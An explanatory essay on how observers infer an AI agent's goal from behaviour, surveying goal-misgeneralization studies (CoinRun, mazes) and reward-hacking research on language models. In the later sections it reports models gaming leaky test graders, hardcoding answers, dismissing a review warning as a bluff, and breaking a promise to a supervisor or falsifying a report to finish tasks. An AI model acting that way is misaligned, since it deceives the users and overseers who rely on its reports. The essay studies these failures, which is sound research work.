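# Whether observers choose an AI agent's goal: evidence from goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

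## What does it mean to call a system goal-directed because of how it behaves?

A system is goal-directed if it acts towards some outcome. A falcon hunting a vole is goal-directed, but most people would say a stone rolling down a hill is not. People ordinarily say the falcon hunts because it wants the vole, and that explanation works well enough for animals. It works less well for a heat-seeking missile, and it is hard to know what wanting something would mean for an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself, in a game or on a computer). Such an agent usually runs on a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can simply read a goal off those numbers.

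One old response is to leave wants out and define goal-directedness by behaviour. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces the idea to the 1940s, when the behaviour of thermostats and guided weapons had begun to look much like keeping warm or hunting. Philosophers such as Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel then developed it into a theory based on two main properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it reaches an outcome from various starting points or by various routes, and persistent if it corrects for disturbances and gets back on course. For example, a falcon will head for nearby prey from anywhere in a field, and will turn to follow if the prey bolts.

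Anyone can test whether a system is goal-directed in this sense without examining its internals. The observer chooses an outcome or set of outcomes, called the target, and then changes the starting state, the surroundings or the course of events. These changes are called perturbations. A system passes the perturbation test for a target if it reaches that target across a range of perturbations.

In Tugby's formulation, plasticity and persistence both hold "with respect to a specific outcome", so somebody has to choose a target before observing anything. The falcon is plastic and persistent about catching prey, but not about finishing the day at the north end of the field. The question "is the falcon goal-directed?" therefore has an answer only once somebody names a target, though the answer may then be the same for everyone who runs the test.

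### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a modern version. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome "across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles". The definition doesn't depend on feelings or inner states. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say it of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants a little in this sense, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

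Wanting in this behavioral sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ranks a wasp above a thermostat on this scale because the wasp can handle a wider range of problems.

Soares's main claim is that this sort of wanting and the ability to finish long tasks are more or less the same thing. Long tasks involve surprises, and a system that went off course after each one would never finish. In 2023 Soares could assume that AI was poor at both, but that assumption is now out of date. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person around 12 hours. If Soares is right, such agents must keep returning to some target or other.

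Which target a system pursues is a separate question. Soares claims that an AI can do what it takes to achieve a training target without wanting that target in particular, though he acknowledges that his post offers even less argument for this claim. Early humans sought good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which together brought them many descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes, but humans later invented birth control. In terms of the perturbation test, both sex and descendants had passed as targets because the ancestral environment had never contained the perturbation that separates them. Similarly, an agent could pass the test for its training target in every situation that training contains and fail it in the first new one.

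### A ball in a valley, and a ball with a robot

Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more exact definition in 2020. What Flint calls an optimizing system tends to end up in a small set of arrangements, the target configuration set, when it starts anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must still tend to end up there when it is perturbed along the way.

Flint requires a system that starts anywhere in the basin to move towards the target set, which must be small compared with the basin. A perturbation that moves the system within the basin may change its route and arrival time, but the system will still head for the target set. If a perturbation pushes it out of the basin, it might not. The size requirement excludes a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, because the target set and the basin both consist of the arrangements with the water inside. A drop that gets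 out has no tendency to return.

Flint's simplest physical case is a ball in a valley. The system is the valley and the ball together, *B* contains every position on the slopes, and *T* is the ball at the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom if something nudges it or changes its speed as it rolls, but it is robust only to a narrow range of changes. A push over the ridge sends it somewhere else, reshaping it into a cube stops it rolling, and a barrier across the slope stops it short of the bottom. It is still more robust than a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it, or a table of moving billiard balls, where a nudge to one ball changes where all of them stop.

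Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom leaves *T* and the range of starting positions unchanged, but the barrier no longer stops the ball, because the robot lifts it over. A capable enough robot could presumably carry the cube down too. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, with gravity alone giving weak optimisation and gravity plus a robot giving a stronger kind. The robot also brings new weaknesses. Cutting a wire may stop it altogether. Flipping the sign in the right calculation will make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley, which changes the target but leaves the robot just as good at getting past barriers.

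Many philosophers would not count the bare ball as goal-directed. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent about reaching the bottom, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel had already conceded that if every such case counted as goal-directed, nearly everything would, and the label would distinguish nothing. Among the proposed fixes, Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) defines a goal as an attractor, a state or pattern that a system settles into from many starting points, but only in systems far from equilibrium, which excludes the marble. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) notes that this restriction also excludes Lenia, a simulated world of lifelike moving patterns that meets many of the classic criteria but has no explicit energy variable.

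*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* uses knowledge as the criterion. A goal-directed system can go uphill for a while, in a particular direction, because a lower point lies beyond. By that standard, the robot at the barrier is goal-directed and the ball is not. This seems the more useful fix for AI agents, which do find their way around obstacles. With these agents, identifying the goal is harder than establishing that they are goal-directed.

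### What the observer has to supply

To analyze the ball's behavior, the observer has to supply a target, a range of perturbations and a boundary around the system. These decisions are easy to miss because the case is so simple.

The target of Israel Scheffler's cat is harder to guess than the bottom of the valley. In Tugby's retelling, the cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. It would have chased a mouse, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, so its crouching fits more than one target. Success at one goal can also hide other influences on behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language-model agent into small grid worlds and named the goal in its prompt, the written instructions it receives. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way, it got through every time. In other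 grids, the key opened nothing but still influenced what the agent did. An observer who tests only for the goal in the prompt will record the successes and may never check whether keys influence the agent.

No system withstands every disturbance, and persistence in Tugby's formulation covers only those "within a certain range". The chess program adapts to any legal move, but as a reader objected in the comments on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, it does nothing if someone flips the board over. Whether it "wants" to win therefore depends on whether the test includes flipping the board. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks it up in a giant table. They play identically under the usual rules, so no number of those games would tell them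 apart. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the program that calculates still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone.

The system's boundary matters for the ball, which gets past a barrier to the bottom only if the system includes the robot, and it matters more for language models. Another commenter on Soares's post imagined drawing a box around a model that simply responds to its input, and finding no worrying wants inside. If the box also includes the scaffold, the surrounding program that keeps asking the model for the next step, the whole system may pursue a target stubbornly. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano added that a new prompt gives such a system a new target, so the user can control what it "wants".

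*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) lists three things the observer must choose besides the system's boundary: reference variables for deciding whether the system causes its own actions, a principle for telling when it is meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

### Words for trained agents

Most of the agents discussed here are trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. After each action, the training process gives a reward, a number that depends on the action and the situations before and after it, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The intended objective is what the designers wanted the agent to achieve. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues,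 2021) uses that term for the reward function itself. This causes no problem when the reward matches what the designers wanted, but sometimes it doesn't, so it is safer to keep the two separate.

A proxy is an outcome that coincides with the intended objective in training but may not do so later. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards throughout. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, no single choice satisfies both objectives.

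What a system heads for reveals something about its behavioural objective, which is the objective it appears to be optimising, judging by its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tie this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. They admit that, by this definition, even a brick or a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave exactly as it does. Such an objective fits the behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing beyond it. Rohin Shah wants to exclude "goals" of this sort too, but concedes not knowing how, in theory, to separate them from other goals.

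We can use these terms to distinguish three ways a trained agent can disappoint its designers. In what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization, the agent loses its skill in new conditions. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skill but pursues an unintended objective, even though its training reward was correct. In reward hacking, it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, by exploiting what *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes as omissions or artifacts in the measured objective.

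One agent can show both failures of generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it did not know in advance. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following. It skilfully avoided obstacles but scored worse than if it had stood still, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating.

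When its partner is the wrong-way bot, this agent passes a test for following its partner but fails a test for visiting the spheres in the right order, on the same run. Shah and colleagues allow that several goals may be consistent with an agent's behaviour in a given setting, and their definition does not require the agent to represent any of them internally. Similarly, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to fetch a coin in the video game CoinRun heads for the end of the level even when the coin is elsewhere, and reward-hacking agents satisfy the grader, the automatic process that scores their output, without doing the task. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Yet the agent would have followed the wrong-way bot whoever was watching. If an agent's behaviour passes the test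 for one goal and fails the test for another, which goal does it have, and who or what determines that?

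## What did the CoinRun agent do, and which targets fit its behaviour?

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers built to see whether agents trained on some levels could play others. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the player's character starts at the far left of each level and the only coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. The level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like and still have new ones for testing.

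Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 such levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent reached the coin reliably. It also reached the wall and the end of the level, and moved as far right as it could, because the four outcomes always occur together in these levels. An observer who changed only the platforms and monsters could choose any of the four as the target, and the agent would pass the perturbation test.

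These experiments are several years old, and the agents are much smaller than today's language models. The experiments are still useful because the game is easy to alter. Researchers can move the coin, hide it or let the agent walk through the wall to separate outcomes that always coincided in training.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues first put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and went on to the right-hand end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. In Shah and colleagues' videos of their own CoinRun agent, the agent reaches the end without the coin, and the episode times out with no reward. *CoinRun*, by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), shows an agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view just behind the agent.

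The agent often gets the coin even though it seems not to pursue it. A coin in the middle of a level may lie on the route to the end. When Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it took the coin in 59.13% of them. To interpret that number, we need to know how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it.

Armstrong and colleagues compared their agent with a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The random program got the coin 55.50% of the time, 3.63 percentage points less than the agent. That gap is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the coin attracted the agent. The random program doesn't avoid monsters or lava, so it misses some coins because it dies first. Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole gap.

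Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would capture an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the coin and ran on to the end less often than this baseline predicted, so it apparently took the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would. Their figures are not comparable with the 59.13% because the two groups used different baselines, as a member of Langosco's group confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues.

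Shah and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agent scored nearly the same with a visible coin as with an invisible one. It was equally good at dodging monsters in both cases, so only seeing the coin could have changed its score. At most, then, the coin weakly influenced some of these agents.

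The baselines also show that a success rate means little by itself. An agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels has not passed the test for the coin if it would have done nearly as well while ignoring the coin's position.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches the same verdict by asking whether the agent intended to get the coin. On its account, someone who acts to bring about an outcome would act differently if that outcome were already guaranteed. For example, a person walking to the shop for milk would stay at home if there were milk in the fridge. The CoinRun agent goes to the end of the level even when the coin is guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when the coin is right in front of it, so it counts as intending to get the coin. This test assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of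 what causes what in the game.

### Going through the wall

The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, which stood beside the coin in every training level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

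"The wall" as a target could mean only touching the wall, or being at the wall and staying there. The agent passes the first test, because it can't go through the wall without touching it, but fails the second. An observer has to decide which to test.

Another part of the same network, the critic, assigned a high value to the wall. Langosco and colleagues used a common design with two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to improve the actor. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) explain in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early report on these experiments, that the agent does not use the critic when it chooses an action. The actor can therefore choose actions that the critic rates poorly.

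Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, and the agent then walked through the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, which makes it harder to say what goal the whole network had.

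It is less certain whether the network responds to the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin showed up occasionally, so they allow that it may matter somewhat.

In the 2021 report, jbkjr and Langosco also examined a CoinRun agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of what such agents' networks detect. The agent's critic seemed to assign value to the coin in ordinary levels, but generally not when the coin was elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, commented that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so more than the coin's position had changed. He still had no doubt that the agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level".

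*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence that the network does not represent the coin. The researchers let a standard CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next action. If a misplaced coin made the agent uncertain, it should have asked for help when it encountered one, but it rarely did. It asked most often at the far right wall, where every successful training level had ended.

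Trinh and colleagues then trained a second program to decide when the expert should take over. When this program received the game image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. They suggest the most likely explanation is that the agent's features do not represent the coin, in which case the agent could not have been heading for it.

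### The candidates that remain

The table below gives the results for an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. "Being at the wall" means reaching the wall and staying there. "Reaching the end of the level" means getting as far as possible from the start, in any direction, and "moving right" means getting as far right as possible. The agent sometimes dies on the way, so a pass does not mean it succeeded every time.

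| Change to the game | Getting the coin | Being at the wall | Reaching the end of the level | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New level, coin still beside the right-hand wall | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Coin in a random place | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| End wall made permeable | Untested | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Level runs from right to left | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

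The second row rules out the coin, and the third rules out being at the wall. Reaching the end of the level and moving right both still fit the behaviour. The 2021 report mostly describes the agent's objective as getting to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use both descriptions in their later paper and favour "move right" after the permeable-wall test. That test distinguishes moving right from being at the wall, but not from reaching the end, because the end was still on the right.

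A mirrored level might show whether the agent is heading for the end or moving right. If it started on the right of a level that stretched to the left, an agent heading for the end would go left, while an agent moving right would press against the nearest wall. But an agent that has only ever played from left to right might do neither, because it could lose its skill when the level is reversed. We then couldn't infer its target from the test.

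"Moving right" also needs qualification. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which their standard agent stays on the left because monsters block the way. It can't be trying to move right at every step, so a better description might be that it gets as far right as it can without dying. Each such refinement adds another candidate that fits the results so far, and some candidates couldn't be told apart by any change to the game.

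As with the falcon, the verdict depends on the target, but everyone who watches the agent will see it run past the coin and through the wall. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for distinguishing agents from devices, but they base their conclusions about CoinRun on changes to the game like these.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Results were less clear-cut in other games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then moved it to random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In further training runs, they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agent did at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

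Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in a five-by-five region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so neither target fits its behaviour consistently.

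Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, and they were right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to get there, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent to it. "Go to the cheese if it is close, and otherwise to the corner" fits the agent's behaviour better than the cheese or the corner alone.

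This agent tracks the cheese's position, even though it sometimes ignores the cheese. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of numbers inside the network) that followed this position. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the action changed in only 11%.

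A second maze experiment removed location as a clue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in random places, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. This counts as goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Its training and behaviour are the same in either case.

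"Yellow things" was a poor description too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They first noticed that, in the original set-up, shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this flaw, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the yellow gem.

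Much of what had looked like a preference for colour over shape came from how colour is encoded in the agent's input. The agent receives the picture as separate red, green and blue grids, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. One that relies on the green grid has trouble detecting a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, but it can easily detect a green line. Which grid an agent relied on could change with the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the training levels. An observer thinking only of colours and shapes would not have listed "shows up in the green grid" as a candidate target.

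In the third game, the agent picks up keys, uses one to open each chest, and gets a reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was always useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

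Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on the 2021 report suggested that the agent instead wants to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. When the agent gets stuck on the pictures, it never gets to the stage of opening all the chests, so those episodes can't show which interpretation is right.

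### Changing the target through training

Slightly varying the coin's position during training can give the CoinRun agent a different target. When Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin and ran on to the end far less often. A commenter on the 2021 report put the fall at about two thirds. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end, and found that placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to get it wherever it was.

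Armstrong and colleagues changed the agent's target without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their proprietary method compared pictures from ordinary levels with pictures from 50 levels where the coin had moved, and produced two guesses at the reward. One matched getting the coin and the other matched going right. After a person picked the coin guess, the agent trained on it and then took the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two guesses, with no person choosing between them, took it in 65.42%. The agent trained on the coin guess also went back for a coin behind it, whereas the standard agent in the same situation kept jumping at the wall.

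The 2% figure does not hold in other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built new versions of the mazes and varied the share of training levels that separated the intended objective from the proxy. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The game with keys and chests also required about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

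They also proved that training can accept an agent that pursues the proxy even when a few levels separate it from the intended objective. Suppose the best possible score in any level is 1 and the worst is 0, and a fraction α of the training levels separate the two objectives. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this one. The experiments show that agents do learn the wrong target in practice.

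To fix this, they kept choosing levels where the agent scored furthest below the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice at those levels. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the targets. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

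The best-fitting target can also change while a single agent is training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed firmly for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and after that it learned to go straight to the cheese. An observer who tested the agent in the middle stage would have found that the corner region fitted its behaviour better than the cheese, but might have found the opposite a few thousand training steps later.

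Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when agents learn one goal after another. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, giving 12 agents a single goal and the other 96 two goals in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

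A ranking of objects predicted the agents' choices well. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on some of the pairs, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the others. These predictions, which included choices between objects that had never been the agents' goal in training, were right 89.73% of the time. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem had suggested. Agents with two goals kept some of their attraction to features of the first, even when the second didn't share them.

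## Which target do reward-hacking agents reach reliably?

The CoinRun agent earns nothing when it runs past the coin, because the game still rewards what the designers wanted. A reward hacker scores well on the reward used to train it. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it was trained on cases where high-scoring behavior differed from what the designers wanted, and training reinforced whatever behavior scored well.

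Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, produced this result in four small language models. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and rewarded programs that passed an automatic test run. The test run had known weaknesses. For example, a program could end the run before it recorded any failures, or return an object that counted as equal to every expected answer. They also checked each program with a stricter grader that blocked these tricks, but did not use its results in the reward.

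When the prompt described the tricks, all four models passed the leaky grader increasingly often during training, while their pass rate under the strict grader stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. In a second version, the prompt did not mention hacking, and the models knew about the tricks only from documents in their earlier training. Their pass rate under the leaky grader again rose above their pass rate under the strict one. The two Qwen models did pass the strict grader on some problems, but mostly by hardcoding the answers to test cases, so even the strict grader is an imperfect measure of the task.

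### Candidate targets for a reward hacker

An agent like this can be tested for at least three targets: doing the task as its designers intended, passing the tests, and satisfying whatever it believes is grading it. The last two can differ because an agent may believe, rightly or wrongly, that its grader looks at more than the tests, such as the style of the code or the honesty of the final message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to want to learn how the scorer worked more than to obtain the answers, and that they tried to get around a check the scorer did not make.

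An agent pursuing any of the three targets behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended work. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list, the tests check that it sorts correctly, and the agent believes that these tests decide its score. A correct function does the task, passes the tests and satisfies the grader. Someone who sees only cases like this can't tell which target the agent is pursuing, just as nobody could tell from CoinRun's training levels whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall.

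More varied training is less likely to help here than it was in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels meant that an agent lost reward by running past it. An agent that tries to satisfy its grader loses no reward on any task, however varied, as long as it is right about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training then has no way to penalise the strategy.

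A narrower candidate is the trick itself. An agent might have learned to skip difficult tests without any general tendency to seek a high score. Hu and colleagues' models settled on particular tricks when they had learned about them from documents. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the test run early, while the larger Qwen model usually altered how the run reported its results. Nobody could tell from those programs alone whether a model was aiming at the trick or at passing the tests, because it could use the trick in either case.

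Researchers can separate the task from the tests as possible targets by closing the loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels an answer a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that any report of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole closes. An agent that keeps trying the old trick may have learned only that trick. If it switches to honest work or finds another loophole, it might be aiming to pass the tests or to satisfy the grader. To find out which, researchers have to keep the task the same and change what the agent believes about its grader.

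*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses a prompt that asks for an odd or even number but also contains a field offering a reward for the opposite kind. It tests this prompt on checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) of o3, an older OpenAI model. A late checkpoint chose the rewarded kind of number more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

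The late checkpoint still did this when the researchers reworded the instructions, and even when they wrote the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language. It also followed fields named "score" or "grade", but not "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the idea of reward and not to just any conspicuous hint. Warning it that a person would review its reasoning did not stop it completely, and in some runs it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

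When a prompt sets up the conflict, a capable model may recognise it as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users against the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Judged by its behaviour alone, the model would have seemed to care more about users than about the grader.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

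Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, academic papers and company memos, set in a world where some claim about the grader was true. They then trained the model under study on these documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

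Most of the experiments concern choices of Python style that have no right answer. A program can build a list with a list comprehension, a single compact expression, or with a for-loop that adds one item at a time. It can put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors as they arise or stop at the first one.

The first version of the method described the preferences of only one authority. The researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known authority. It failed to identify the right one because each model's style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

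The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, which aimed to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that a fictional EU regulation required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want its code to follow EU law, so it used them. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Belief transfer could also affect a model that cares only about users, which might learn that graders reward comprehensions and infer that users like them too.

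To prevent this, the final version makes the grader's preferences conflict with the users' preferences. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then write programs for the same tasks.

Let *G* be the grader, *D* the opposing authority, *f* a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* its alternative. If *R* is the share of programs that have feature *f*, the gap is:

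*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows neither the grader nor users has a gap of zero, and one that follows users over the grader has a negative gap. If a model tends to use comprehensions anyway, both rates rise and the effect mostly cancels out.

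It doesn't cancel completely, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore often use log-odds, replacing each rate *p* with ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 75% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 96%, because both triple the odds.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, when the grader was pitted against the user, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

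On three other sets of coding tasks, the method still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version sided slightly with the grader on average, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version of the model, not to the method. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the user version had learned its target least well. When asked directly what it optimised for, the user version named users 82% of the time, whereas the grader version named the grader 99% of the time.

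That explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. The check supports comparisons between two versions of a model better than it supports claims about which authority a single model puts first.

Training on the documents also weakened the targets the method was supposed to measure. Before training, each version acted for its own authority in about 70% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards, the versions did so in 37% to 46% of them, though each still favoured its own authority about three times as often as either of the other authorities.

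### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities-focused part of o3's training. These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three authorities changed much less. If the late checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some of the other sets.

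They also tested a more consequential choice. The model had to complete a coding task with an editing tool that required admin rights. To get those rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could then keep the promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish the task.

One copy of the late checkpoint had trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke its promise 87% of the time. A second copy, trained on documents with those preferences swapped, broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the two checkpoints.

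The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise almost every time, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

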